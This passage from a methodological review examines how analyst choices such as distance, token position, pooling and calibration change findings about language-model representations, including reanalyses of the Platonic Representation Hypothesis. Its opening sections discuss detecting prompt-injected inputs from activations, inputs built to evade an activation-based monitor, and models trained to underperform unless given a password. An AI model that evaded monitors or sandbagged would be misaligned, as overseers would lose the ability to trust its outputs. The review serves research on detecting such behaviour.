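In *Holes in Latent Space*, Fay, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether topology distinguishes a model's representations of clean and adversarially altered inputs. Each input combined a user's request with a retrieved text, and the altered texts contained an inserted instruction. For each of six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, they drew 64 subsamples of clean inputs and 64 of altered inputs, with 4,096 inputs in each subsample, and reduced each subsample's bars to 41 summaries. After removing highly correlated summaries, they trained a logistic regression on 70% of the subsamples. The regression classified the remaining 30% perfectly in every model.

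This result is about batches of inputs, which are much easier to classify than single inputs. If altered inputs differed from clean ones by a tenth of a standard deviation on some quantity, a classifier using that quantity would be right about 52% of the time on single inputs but more than 99.9% of the time on averages of 4,096. The same inputs also appear in both training and test batches, because 64 batches of 4,096 require 262,144 draws from a dataset of about 62,000 inputs.

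Fay and colleagues varied the number and size of the subsamples on Mistral 7B. In the middle and last layers, 30 subsamples of 100 inputs were enough for perfect classification, while the first layer needed at least 500 subsamples. In the middle layer, the distance between the clean and altered groups, relative to the spread within them, grew with subsample size but was almost the same for 1,000 and 1,500 inputs. It changed little with the number of subsamples. The separation in this model's later layers is therefore robust to both choices.

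It is less clear what the separation means. The most influential summary was usually the average length of the component bars, which measures how spread out the points are. The analysis used raw Euclidean distances, so longer vectors alone could increase this average. Fay and colleagues also found larger average cosine distances among altered inputs in deeper layers, where they had subtracted baseline activations, so vector length is probably not the whole explanation. But they did not test whether a simple measure of spread would classify the batches equally well.

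Fay and colleagues interpret the difference as compression, in which altered inputs give fewer loops that form later and last longer. The component bars were longer for altered inputs in all six models, but the results for loops were less consistent. In the last layer of Phi-3-mini, altered inputs had 136 more loops than clean ones, and in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 the direction of the difference varied between layers. They also compared models trained to underperform unless the prompt contained a password. Classification was again perfect, but in Mistral the loops formed later without the password in the first two layers tested and later with it in the last three, so an analyst who examined only one layer could have reported either direction.

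In another test, on inputs designed to evade an activation-based monitor, the direction of the result depended on whether the mean or the median was used. From clean to altered inputs, the median length of the component bars rose from 56.07 to 58.85, but the mean fell from 55.43 to 51.73. Fay and colleagues attribute the fall to a few points that merged very early, and prefer the median because it is less sensitive to them. This is reasonable, but the mean mattered most in their main analysis. The clean cloud also had 64 component bars and the altered one 50, so the clouds differed in size. This could explain part of the drop from 12 loops to 4, although reducing the loops in proportion to the bars would have left about 9.

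Fay and colleagues ran a stricter control on a different analysis. They plotted each coordinate of an activation vector as a point, using its values at two successive layers, and compared the loops the points formed for clean and altered inputs. The difference disappeared when they paired coordinates at random across the two layers, so it depends on how values carry over from one layer to the next. However, random pairing also destroys any ordinary correlation between the layers, so the control cannot show that the loops contain information beyond that correlation.

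### How studies justify their distance

Malhotra et al. and Fay et al. used Euclidean distance without comparing it with an alternative. Athreya and Rosen chose cosine distance because they argue that a vector's direction holds most of its meaning, and that Euclidean distances become nearly equal in high dimensions while cosine distances remain informative. The second reason is weak, because for vectors of length 1 the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, so if one set of distances is nearly equal, the other is too. Athreya and Rosen's software also offers Euclidean, geodesic and other distances, which they say bring out different structure, but all their reported results use cosine.

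Shaw, Li and colleagues (2026) gave more specific reasons in *Topological Simplification in Predictive Coding Networks*. They studied small networks, not language models, and wanted distances they could compare across layers. For artificial data with nine known components, they used geodesic distance, the number of steps between two points on a graph that joins each point to its $k$ nearest neighbours. For each of 1,000 random subsets of the input data, they found the smallest $k$ that recovered all nine components, then chose the most common value, 14. This calibrates $k$ on the input, but the right value may differ in later layers, where the true shape is unknown.

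Shaw and colleagues had no known answer to calibrate against for images of handwritten digits, so they divided the Euclidean distances in each layer by the largest one to remove differences in overall size. In the example with the ring, this scaling makes the result depend on a single outlier. At a fixed radius of 0.6, an analyst would find a loop in the six scaled points, but two components and no loop if the outlier were included. Shaw and colleagues tried radii from 0.1 to 0.9 and focused on 0.2 and 0.3, because smaller radii left the points in fragments and larger ones quickly joined them all. They found that the number of components fell with depth in both datasets, but this was not a controlled test of distance because the data and the distance changed together.

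There is little direct evidence on how the choice of distance affects conclusions. The noisy circles show that it can affect whether an analysis finds a known loop, but those data are artificial. *The Shape of Word Embeddings* (2024) compares languages by the topology of their word vectors, using both Euclidean and cosine distance. Neither distance was clearly better, and loops were more informative than components or cavities under both. But those are fixed vectors for single words. None of these studies recomputed the bars of a large language model's activations with a second distance to see whether a conclusion changed.

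That test would be fairly quick to run. Fay and colleagues needed about 37 seconds for each set of bars and about five hours for all six models on four graphics processors. Repeating the analysis with cosine distance should take about as long, and their tests suggest that much smaller subsamples would be enough in the later layers.

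## Conflicting studies: token position and what counts as a data point

Before setting the distance measure, normalisation or neighbourhood size, the analyst has to pick which points to analyse, and this choice can reverse a result. Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, found that shuffling text lowers the peak in intrinsic dimension in a model's early to middle layers. Viswanathan and colleagues found that shuffling raises it, even though both teams used GRIDE and tested four of the same models.

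### Two designs

Cheng and colleagues drew 20-word sequences from three corpora, ignoring sentence boundaries, and kept only the last token's vector. Each estimate used 10,000 sequences. For the shuffled version, they shuffled all the words in a corpus before dividing it into sequences, so each sequence contained 20 unrelated words. On ordered text, the peak in dimension began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20, except in OPT, where it ran from about layer 17 to 23. The dimension stayed low at every layer on shuffled text.

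Viswanathan and colleagues estimated dimension separately for each prompt, using the cloud of vectors from all 1,024 of its tokens. Their prompts were the first 1,024 tokens of each of 2,244 documents. They shuffled a prompt by cutting it into equal blocks, from 256 tokens down to a single token, and permuting the blocks. In an example prompt run through Llama, the peak rose with the degree of shuffling. The average over all 2,244 prompts was also higher for fully shuffled text, and two other estimators gave the same result. Replacing words with random ones had a similar effect, visible even with 10% of the words replaced.

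| | Last token of many texts | All tokens of one text |
|---|---|---|
| Points per estimate | 10,000 | 1,024 |
| Text before each point | About 19 words | 0 to 1,023 tokens |
| Shuffling | Across the whole corpus | Within the prompt |
| Neighbours used by GRIDE | $k$ and $2k$, with $k$ from 8 to 256 | 2 and 4 |
| Effect of shuffling on the peak | Lowers it | Raises it |

### The claim that the peak marks an abstraction phase

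Cheng and colleagues interpret the peak as the phase in which a model first builds a full linguistic analysis of its input. They cite the shuffling result and the absence of a peak in untrained models. They also trained small classifiers on each layer's vectors. Classifiers for surface features, such as sentence length, became less accurate through the peak. Classifiers for swapped words, implausible words, sentiment and toxicity reached roughly their best accuracy within it.

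This evidence links the peak to a change in what the vectors contain, but it doesn't show that abstraction needs high dimension. Accuracy on the linguistic tasks stayed high after the dimension fell from its peak. Cheng and colleagues call for experiments that constrain the dimension of particular layers to test whether the connection is causal.

They also report that different models have similar representations at their peaks. They measured this with information imbalance, which finds each input's nearest neighbour in one system and averages the ranks of those neighbours in the other. Linear CKA gave broadly similar results, but RSA and neighbourhood overlap gave no interpretable results, so this part of the claim depends on the similarity measure.

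The argument from shuffled text does not carry over to the all-token design, where shuffled prompts also have a peak, and a higher one. A peak alone therefore does not show that the model is analysing well-formed language. Pooling may also change the conclusion. Cheng and colleagues note that Valeriani and colleagues, who averaged the tokens of each sequence, found semantic information emerging while the dimension was falling. The two studies also tested for semantic information differently, so pooling may not be the only cause of the difference.

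### Testing the explanation for the disagreement

Viswanathan and colleagues reproduced both results with Llama and the same 2,244 documents. For the last-token version, they took a 20-token stretch from each document and shuffled tokens only within that stretch. The peak was again lower for shuffled text. The disagreement therefore does not come from different models or corpora, or from shuffling across a whole corpus.

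Context length is also an unlikely cause. Haim and McNamee compared ordered and shuffled Wikipedia sequences of 15 tokens and of 500 to 600 tokens, using one token near the end from each sequence. The participation ratio tended to be higher for ordered text at both lengths.

Neighbourhood size is more suspect, because Cheng and colleagues chose $k$ by eye for each combination of model, corpus and text type. They used a different $k$ for ordered and shuffled text in 12 of 15 cases. However, the shuffled text had the larger $k$ in only six of those 12, while the gap had the same direction in all five models. Halving or doubling $k$ also made little difference to the ordered profiles.

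The remaining possible cause is the choice of data point, which is also where Viswanathan and colleagues look for an explanation. They argue that texts or tokens with shared meaning have a lower dimension. This could explain why all-token estimates are around 10 and last-token estimates around 40, since the tokens of one prompt have more in common than the last tokens of unrelated prompts. But it does not explain the effect of shuffling. Viswanathan and colleagues write that the last tokens of shuffled texts have a lower dimension because they share less meaning, whereas within a prompt they argue that sharing more meaning lowers the dimension.

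A simple decomposition explains the two directions better. Write the vector of token $t$ in prompt $p$ as

$$x_{p,t}=a_p+b_{p,t}$$

where $a_p$ is the average over the prompt's tokens and $b_{p,t}$ is the token's deviation from it. Within one prompt, the distance between two tokens is $\lVert b_{p,t}-b_{p,s}\rVert$. The average cancels, so nothing that all the tokens share, such as a common topic component, can affect the estimate. Between the last tokens of two prompts, the distance is

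$$\lVert (a_p-a_q)+(b_{p,T}-b_{q,T})\rVert$$

which includes the differences between prompts.

Shuffling can reduce the variety of $a$ while increasing the variety of $b$. Suppose $a$ varies in 10 directions and $b$ in 5 others in ordered text, and shuffling changes these numbers to 2 and 8. If both parts vary on the scale being measured, the last-token dimension falls from 15 to 10 and the all-token dimension rises from 5 to 8. Such opposite changes are plausible for real text. Ordered texts differ in grammar and meaning in ways a model can detect, while jumbled texts are much alike. Within an ordered text, nearby words belong to the same phrases and constrain one another, and shuffling removes those constraints.

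The decomposition shows that the findings are compatible, but not that this explanation for their difference is correct. Researchers could test the explanation by keeping 1,024 points per estimate and drawing them from one prompt, then 32 prompts, then 1,024. If it is right, the effect of shuffling should change sign as the number of prompts increases.

The two findings are therefore about different kinds of variation, one between texts and the other within a text. A claim that shuffling raises or lowers "the dimension of a model's representations" is incomplete unless it specifies which kind of variation was measured.

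The same ambiguity affects the relation between dimension and surprisal, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token. Viswanathan and colleagues compared their results with those of Cheng and colleagues and of an earlier study by Cheng, Kervadec and Baroni:

| One observation | Estimator | Rank correlation with surprisal | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset, run through OPT | Expected simplex skewness | 0.51 | 0.01 |
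| A dataset, run through OPT | TwoNN | 0.13 | 0.5 |
| A combination of model and corpus | GRIDE, larger $k$ | −0.46 | 0.09 |
| A prompt, run through OPT | TwoNN | 0.69 | < 0.01 |

The negative correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only 15 combinations of model and corpus. But it could be real without contradicting the last row. Better models may have higher peaks, even though for any one model, prompts that are harder to predict have higher dimension.

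### What each position can contain

Causal attention passes information only forwards, so the vector for "The" in "The capital of France is" cannot contain anything about France at any layer. If every prompt opens with the same token, the vectors at that position are identical and there is no geometry to measure.

The last token can reflect the whole prompt, but it does not have to summarize it, because models are trained to predict the next token and later tokens can attend directly to earlier ones. It may mostly contain information useful for predicting the next token. Designers of safety monitors also have to choose which tokens to use. Viswanathan and colleagues' classifier of malicious prompts uses every token, while a deception probe might use only a few.

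The last token's representation also depends on where the sentence stops. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (Baroni, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares sentences such as "The potters that the politicians advised were waiting" with easier ones such as "The politicians advised the potters that were waiting". The harder type had higher intrinsic dimension in the layers up to the peak seen on ordinary text. In later layers, the difference disappeared or, in four of six models, reversed. Baroni and colleagues suggest that this is because only the easier sentence ends inside a nested clause. If so, the late layers reflect the structure at the final word rather than the difficulty of the whole sentence. Adding a full stop and measuring there would help separate these explanations, because both clauses would then be complete.

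Haim and McNamee tested the effect of the final word more directly. Each of their 1,000 sequences ended in a full stop, so the final tokens differed only in context. They compared these with the fourth-to-last tokens, which had nearly the same context but varied in identity. The participation ratio for the full stops rose and fell in the early layers and then levelled off, while the profile for the fourth-to-last tokens was broader and often had several peaks. Third-to-last tokens gave similar results.

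The ordered text tended to score higher than the shuffled text with both kinds of token, so that result doesn't depend much on which kind is used, but the position and number of peaks do. This matters for the abstraction-phase claim because Cheng and colleagues let the final word vary. Their shuffled sequences had about the same mix of final words as the ordered ones, so the final words are unlikely to explain the difference between the two, but they may have influenced which layers the peak covered. Baroni and colleagues raise the same possibility for one of their own datasets, in which the final words varied and the dimension mostly declined with depth.

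### When pooling should matter

Suppose a researcher wants to separate two groups of texts, and token $t$ differs between the groups by an amount $s_t$ on average. Each token also has noise of equal variance, with correlation $\rho$ between any two positions. Averaging $T$ tokens changes the ratio of signal to noise, relative to using the last token alone, by a factor of

$$G=\frac{\bar s}{s_T}\sqrt{\frac{T}{1+(T-1)\rho}}$$

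where $\bar s$ is the average of the $s_t$. With 100 tokens that all carry the same signal, pooling improves the ratio tenfold if the noise is independent, threefold if $\rho=0.1$, and not at all if $\rho=1$. If only the last token carries the signal and the noise is independent, pooling makes the ratio ten times worse. Pooling should therefore help when many positions carry a weak signal, make little difference when the tokens are near-copies of one another, and do harm when the information arrives late.

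Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, found that averaging vectors across token positions helped greatly for generated tokens but not for prompt tokens. They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B and asked it to imagine each scene. They used CKA, corrected for small-sample bias, to compare its final-layer vectors with those of a vision model given the images. Averaging 128 generated tokens gave a score of 0.41, compared with 0.29 for the best single position. Averaging the prompt's tokens gave 0.18, no better than using one of the later prompt tokens. Causal attention explains the difference, because it prevents a token's vector from reflecting later text. Most prompt tokens come before the end of the caption, so their vectors can't reflect all of it, whereas those of generated tokens can.

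The choice of token also reversed a ranking. Wang and colleagues also measured nearest-neighbour overlap with the vision model, using $k=10$, for which chance is about 0.01:

| Source of the vectors | Last token | Average of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Caption | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| Generated text | 0.029 | 0.121 |

An analyst using last tokens would conclude that the caption gives the better representation, while one using averages would conclude the opposite. The last generated token is a poor choice here because the text stops after 128 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. The best layer also changed, from the middle of the network for prompt tokens to late in the network for generated ones.

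Wang and colleagues argue that different tokens carry complementary information, and that pooling does more than reduce noise. In their main control, they broke the pairing between captions and images, which removed the benefit. This rules out the possibility that averaging vectors always raises the score. But averaging 128 noisy copies of one signal would also improve the match with the correct images and not with random ones, so the control doesn't rule out noise reduction as the explanation. Better evidence is that combining three descriptions of different regions of the same image gave a higher score than any one of them.

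### An effect with pooling and none at the last token

Vasilenko (2026), in *Identity as Attractor*, tested whether Llama 3.1 8B represents seven paraphrases of a document describing an AI agent more similarly than documents describing seven other agents. The original document is about 1,600 tokens long and defines the agent's identity, priorities and memory. The table gives average cosine distances at layer 8.

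| Text used | Pooled: paraphrases | Pooled: other agents | Last token: paraphrases | Last token: other agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole document | 0.011 | 0.026 | 0.234 | 0.238 |
| First 512 tokens | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.761 | 0.747 |
| First 256 tokens | 0.011 | 0.015 | 0.760 | 0.772 |

With pooling, the paraphrases were clearly closer together, and the result held in Gemma 2 9B. There was no significant difference at the last token. Vasilenko shortened the documents to check whether their length had hidden the effect there, and concluded that identity is spread across the whole document.

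However, the shortened documents are not a fair test of the last token. Cutting each text at token 512 makes it end on an arbitrary word, and the distances between last tokens more than tripled. Differences between those words could easily hide any difference between agents. A fairer test would add the same closing sentence to every document and measure at that sentence's last token.

Pooling has its own confound, because an average over a document's tokens retains much of the information about which words the document contains. Documents on the same subject will therefore have similar averages even if the model does little to process them. Vasilenko showed that shared headings and command formats account for only a small part of the effect, but this does not separate shared vocabulary from shared meaning. Comparing averages of the tokens' starting vectors, before any layer has processed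 them, would show how much of the effect vocabulary alone explains. The sample is also small, since all the distances in the main comparison come from 15 documents.

The reported effect sizes are hard to compare. Vasilenko gives 1.9 for whole documents and 3.1 for the first 512 tokens, and infers that shortening the documents strengthens the effect. But the paper's means and standard deviations for whole documents imply an effect size of about 4.4 under the usual formula, so the increase may not be real.

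### A case where the choice made little difference

In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026) divided models' written solutions to math problems into steps, such as recalling a formula or doing arithmetic, and tested whether a step's type could be identified from its vectors. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a step of a given type scores higher for that type than a step of another type does. Guessing would give 0.5. Using the middle token of each step, they found that the types were easiest to separate in the middle layers of all three models.

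They also asked whether steps containing a factual error are harder to classify, and tested this in Qwen3-8B with both the middle token and the average over the step:

| Vector used | Steps without errors | Steps with errors | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle token | 0.937 | 0.920 | 0.017 |
| Average over the step | 0.971 | 0.955 | 0.016 |

Pooling raised both scores by about 0.035 and barely changed the difference between them. In Khaous and Wisniewski's terms, it had a common effect but almost no differential effect.

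Jeong and colleagues found that the signal for a step's type varied a lot between tokens in early layers, where a few cue words carried it, but was spread more evenly across the step in the middle layers. Even a step's first token carried some of the signal, which weakened when they blocked that token's attention to the preceding 30 tokens. When every candidate position carries a similar signal, the choice of position should not change the conclusion. An analyst can check this before choosing a position by measuring how much the result varies between tokens at the layer being studied.

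## Reanalyses of one claim: do models converge on a shared representation?

In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow and train on more data, whether they learn from text, images or sound. Several teams re-examined the evidence in 2026, mostly using the same inputs and models, so their disagreements come largely from analyst choices.

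Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 Wikipedia images to vision models and the matching captions to language models. They measured neighbour overlap with $k=10$ for every pair of layers and kept the highest score. Language models that predicted text better overlapped more with vision models. CKA gave only a "weak trend of alignment between models", according to *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026). The original case for convergence therefore depended mainly on neighbour overlap, which was modest in absolute terms. Koepke and colleagues measured 0.135 between the language model OpenLLaMA 3B and the vision model DINOv2, so on average the two models shared between one and two of each input's ten nearest neighbours.

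### How width inflates CKA

Gröger and colleagues showed that CKA can be far above zero for unrelated representations if they have many coordinates. Suppose every coordinate has variance 1 and is independent of all the others. The true covariance between a coordinate of $X$ and a coordinate of $Y$ is zero, but in a sample of $n$ inputs it misses zero by chance, and its expected square is $1/(n-1)$. CKA's numerator adds up these squares, which cannot cancel out. With $C$ for the matrix of sample covariances, and $d_x$ and $d_y$ for the numbers of coordinates,

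$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert C\rVert_F^2=\frac{d_x d_y}{n-1}$$

If both systems have $d$ coordinates, a similar calculation gives about $d+d^2/(n-1)$ for the denominator. The null baseline is then roughly

$$\frac{d^2/(n-1)}{d+d^2/(n-1)}=\frac{d}{n-1+d}$$

which is close to $d/n$ when $d$ is small. With 1,024 inputs, it is 0.11 for 128 coordinates and 0.80 for 4,096.

Related representations have the same problem. Gröger and colleagues constructed pairs of representations with a true CKA below 1 and proved that the measured CKA still approaches 1 as the number of coordinates grows while the sample size stays fixed. With that many coordinates, all the inputs are almost equally far apart in both representations, so the two sets of inner products look alike.

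Real activations are less extreme because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, give the average CKA over all random re-pairings of the inputs:

$$\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}(X)\,\mathrm{PR}(Y)}}{n-1}$$

PR is the participation ratio. With 1,024 inputs, the baseline is 0.02 for two representations that each have a participation ratio of 20, and 0.29 for two that each have a ratio of 300, however many coordinates they have.

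Neighbour overlap has a much lower baseline. If the systems are unrelated, an input's $k$ neighbours in the second system are in effect a random draw from the other $n-1$ inputs, so each of its neighbours in the first system has a $k/(n-1)$ chance of also being a neighbour in the second. With $k=10$ and $n=1{,}024$, the baseline is 0.0098 at any width.

### How choosing the best layers inflates any score

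Reporting the best of many layer pairs raises the score further. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed, the highest of 4 scores would be about one standard deviation above the mean, and the highest of 16,384, the number of pairs between two 128-layer models, would be about four. Gröger and colleagues prove that the expected maximum of $M$ scores with mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ is at most $\mu+C\sigma\sqrt{\log M}$, where $C$ is a constant, even if the scores are not independent. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the real inflation is smaller, but deeper models still have more chances of a high score. They also tend to be wider, which raises the score of each layer pair.

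### Calibration by shuffling

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high the score gets when the pairing of images and captions is random:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, $T$.
2. Shuffle the inputs of one model, using the same shuffle for all its layers.
3. Recompute the scores and again keep the highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 500 times.
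5. Sort all 501 maxima, including the real one, and use the 476th as the threshold $\tau$.
6. Report $\max\big(0,\ (T-\tau)/(1-\tau)\big)$.

A perfect score stays at 1, and unrelated models score above 0 at most 5% of the time. With a threshold near 0.01, a neighbour overlap of 0.135 becomes about 0.126.

Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum does not give this guarantee. Each unrelated pair would have up to a 5% chance of a positive score, so with 100 independent pairs, the chance of at least one could reach 99.4%. Gröger and colleagues confirmed this problem in simulations of models with up to 128 layers. The maximum kept rising with depth when they calibrated each pair, but stayed level when they calibrated the maximum itself.

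They then repeated the 2024 comparison with 12 language models and 17 vision models, which make 204 pairs. The table shows how strongly each measure correlated with the language models' ranking by performance.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=10$ | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=100$ | 0.79 | 0.79 |

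Gröger and colleagues conclude that models converge only on local neighbourhood relations, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They say the CKA trend disappeared, but it only weakened, to a correlation of 0.45. All 204 pairs scored significantly above chance with both kinds of measure, so some similarity exists. The dispute is about whether similarity in overall geometry grows as models improve.

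The result for unbiased CKA is puzzling. This version already corrects for small samples, and its average over random pairings is exactly zero. Shi and colleagues show that its standard deviation over those pairings is only about 0.0014 with 1,024 inputs, so calibration should change it very little. In their tests, calibration changed the trend in unbiased CKA by 0.06 or less. They ranked models within families, whereas Gröger and colleagues pooled all the families, but it is not obvious why that would make such a large difference.

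### When calibration reverses a trend

Shi and colleagues argue that calibrating the maximum can remove a real trend. They measured the rank correlation between model size and the highest linear CKA score in four families of language models, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Parameters | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56 to 7.1 billion | 0.89 | −0.02 |
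| OpenLLaMA | 3 to 13 billion | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| LLaMA-1 | 7 to 30 billion | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| Pythia | 0.07 to 6.9 billion | 0.93 | 0.89 |

The threshold depends mainly on the layer pair with the highest null baseline, which may not be the pair with the highest real score. Suppose a small model's best score is 0.50 and a large model's is 0.55, both from layer pairs with a null baseline of 0.02. With thresholds of 0.02, the calibrated scores would be 0.49 and 0.54. But if layer pairs that did not produce these scores raise the thresholds to 0.10 and 0.30, the calibrated scores are 0.44 and 0.36, and the small model ranks higher.

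Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its baseline is the same for every layer pair. With CKA, an analyst can avoid it by fixing the layers in advance. When Shi and colleagues used either the middle or the last layer, calibrated CKA kept the sign of its trend with model size in all four families. They had also predicted that calibrating each layer pair first would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but it did not, and the correlation was −0.88.

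So shuffling gives a valid test of whether two models have anything in common, but the calibrated maximum is less reliable for ranking models by how much they share. The claim that global convergence disappears depends heavily on the choice to rank models by that maximum.

Preprocessing can reverse the neighbour trend as well. The 2024 protocol clips unusually large coordinates before scaling each vector to length 1. With this preprocessing, the trends with BLOOMZ model size at the middle layer were 0.70 for CKA and 0.84 for neighbour overlap. With scaling alone, they were −1.00 and −0.92. Massive activations are a plausible cause, because the protocol uses mean pooling for the captions. If so, clipping is the better choice, but the neighbour trend, which remained after calibration, still depends on clipping.

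### Shared neighbours and shared distances

Gröger and colleagues also claim that models agree on which inputs are neighbours but not on how close they are. Their evidence is a version of CKA that gives each pair of inputs the weight $\exp(-\text{distance}^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma=0.1$, most model pairs scored no better than chance. But this setting leaves almost nothing to compare, because almost every input counts as similar only to itself. In Koepke and colleagues' measurements, DINOv2's nearest neighbours among the 1,024 images had an average cosine similarity of 0.80. At that similarity, two vectors of length 1 get a weight of about two billionths.

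In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (September 2026) tested the claim more directly on the same 204 model pairs. They point out that CKA differs from neighbour overlap in two ways, since it covers the whole dataset and depends on distances. To separate these differences, they needed a measure that covers the whole dataset but ignores distances.

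You and colleagues took their measure from persistent homology. The $n-1$ edges along which clusters of the $n$ inputs merge form the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links connecting all the inputs. The measure is the share of these edges that two models have in common. After calibration, it exceeded chance in all 204 model pairs and generally rose with model size. They conclude that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

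That conclusion is weaker than it looks because tree overlap mostly repeats neighbour overlap with $k=1$. An input remains a separate cluster until the radius reaches its nearest neighbour, so the edge to that neighbour always belongs to the tree. Shi and colleagues found that such edges made up about 88% of the edges two models shared. The models usually shared more of the remaining edges than expected by chance, but they could not establish that this number grows with model size.

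The results on distance are more informative. You and colleagues kept the shared neighbours and tree edges fixed, but gave each a weight that falls as the two models' distances diverge:

$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log \tilde D_X-\log \tilde D_Y|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\tilde D$ is a distance divided by the 90th percentile of that model's distances, and $\tau$ controls the strictness (it is not the calibration threshold).

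| $\tau$ | Weight if distances differ by 10% | Neighbour overlap kept | Tree overlap kept | Correlation of neighbour overlap with language model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distance condition | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 6% | 5% | 0.27 |

The percentages must fall, since a smaller $\tau$ penalises every mismatch more. The falling correlation is better evidence, because shrinking all the scores by the same factor would leave it unchanged. But at the strictest settings only close matches in distance count, so noise could also weaken the correlation. The correlation with vision model size fell less, from 0.76 with no distance condition to 0.71 with $\tau=0.1$. The 86% kept at $\tau=1$ also suggests that shared neighbours' distances typically differ by about 17%, which is far from complete disagreement.

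You et al. repeated the analysis after dividing distances by the 50th, 75th or 95th percentile instead. At $\tau=1$, neighbour overlap kept 85% to 87% of its value under every option, and at $\tau=0.01$ it kept about 6%. Replacing distances with cosine similarities gave a similar decline. The loss of agreement is therefore robust to normalisation, but the number of pairs with significant tree overlap at the strictest setting, $\tau=0.0001$, varied with it, from 58 to 109 of the 204.

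### Larger samples, newer models and more captions

With 1,024 inputs, the ten nearest neighbours are about 1% of the data. Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 original items as queries but searched much larger collections for their neighbours. Between OpenLLaMA 3B and DINOv2, overlap with $k=10$ fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million items. That is still about 12,000 times the chance level, but most of the matches they inspected in the large collections were near-duplicate images that their filter had missed. When they increased $k$ to stay at 1% of the collection, overlap remained stable.

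The overlap between two OpenLLaMA models of different sizes stayed at 0.59 to 0.62 with $k=1$ as the collection grew to a million items, so a larger collection does not always reduce overlap. The overlap between text and images still declined when the best layers were chosen again at each collection size, and when the captions were about 500 words long.

Shi and colleagues found the same pattern on a different set of images. With $k=10$, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085 as the number of inputs, $n$, rose from 256 to 16,384. At equal values of $k/n$, the medians for $k=10$ and $k=100$ were within 4% of each other, so the score depends largely on the share of the data in the neighbourhood. This also partly resolves the apparent conflict over whether the shared structure is local or coarse. The "local" neighbourhoods in Gröger and colleagues' study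 were the nearest 1% of a small sample, a scale that Koepke and colleagues call coarse.

Whether more capable language models overlap more with DINOv2 also depends on $k$. Among a million items, they no longer had clearly higher overlap at $k=10$, but they did at $k=10{,}000$.

The answer also depends on the analyst's choice of models and measure of capability. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and extrapolated the 2024 trend to the newer ones. On reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, these predictions were less accurate than using the newer models' average overlap. The old trend partly continued on two tests closer to next-word prediction. Koepke and colleagues give more weight to the reasoning benchmarks because recent models score near the maximum on those two tests.

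One-to-one pairs of images and captions also favour high overlap. When Koepke and colleagues added several generated captions per image, overlap fell although the models had not changed. In the language model, captions of the same image take up places among each other's nearest neighbours, while the vision model still has only one image. Koepke and colleagues rightly treat this as a limitation of the measure. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) adds that a raw score combines how well a language model captures the scene with how sensitive it is to a particular caption's wording. Correcting for this sensitivity changed the ranking of models and the interpretation of trends with scale.

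### What each side can still claim

Supporters of the hypothesis can claim that language and vision models arrange the same inputs far more similarly than chance would produce. With the original preprocessing, this similarity also grew with model size in several older model families when measured over each input's nearest 1% of neighbours. These results are not enough to conclude that the models are arriving at the same representation. Shi and colleagues point out that the idealised version of the hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, but the evidence for agreement is poor for both fine neighbourhoods and exact distances.

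The strongest evidence against full convergence comes from comparing agreement between language and vision models with agreement among models of one type. On a set of labelled photographs, Koepke and colleagues found that CKA between language and vision models reached 83% to 92% of its level between vision models, but RSA reached only 51% to 58%. A few broad directions dominate CKA, while RSA ranks all the pairwise distances. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions does not seem to explain the whole gap.

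Gröger and colleagues are right that raw CKA scores are not comparable between models of different width and depth. But the trends at fixed layers cast doubt on their further claim that only local relations converge. Isola and Cheung, who co-wrote the original hypothesis, also worked on Wang and colleagues' study of generated tokens. That study's main comparison uses unbiased CKA at the final layer, which avoids inflation from both width and depth, but the study was not a reply to the critics.

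All sides also have fewer than 204 independent observations, because the 204 pairs come from only 12 language models in three families. Shi and colleagues' trends include three sizes each of LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA. Three sizes can be ordered in only six ways, so even a perfect trend in either family would arise by chance one time in six, no matter how many vision models were added.

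## Tests against a known answer: which inputs are compared

The teams that re-examined the Platonic Representation Hypothesis showed that its trends depend on clipping, calibration and $k$. Changing a setting can show that a conclusion is fragile, but not which version is correct, because nobody knows how similar a vision model and a language model are. Identifying the correct version requires an answer obtained without the models. Khaous and Wisniewski used the acoustics of vowels as such an answer to test how much the choice of inputs matters.

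### Vowels as an outside reference

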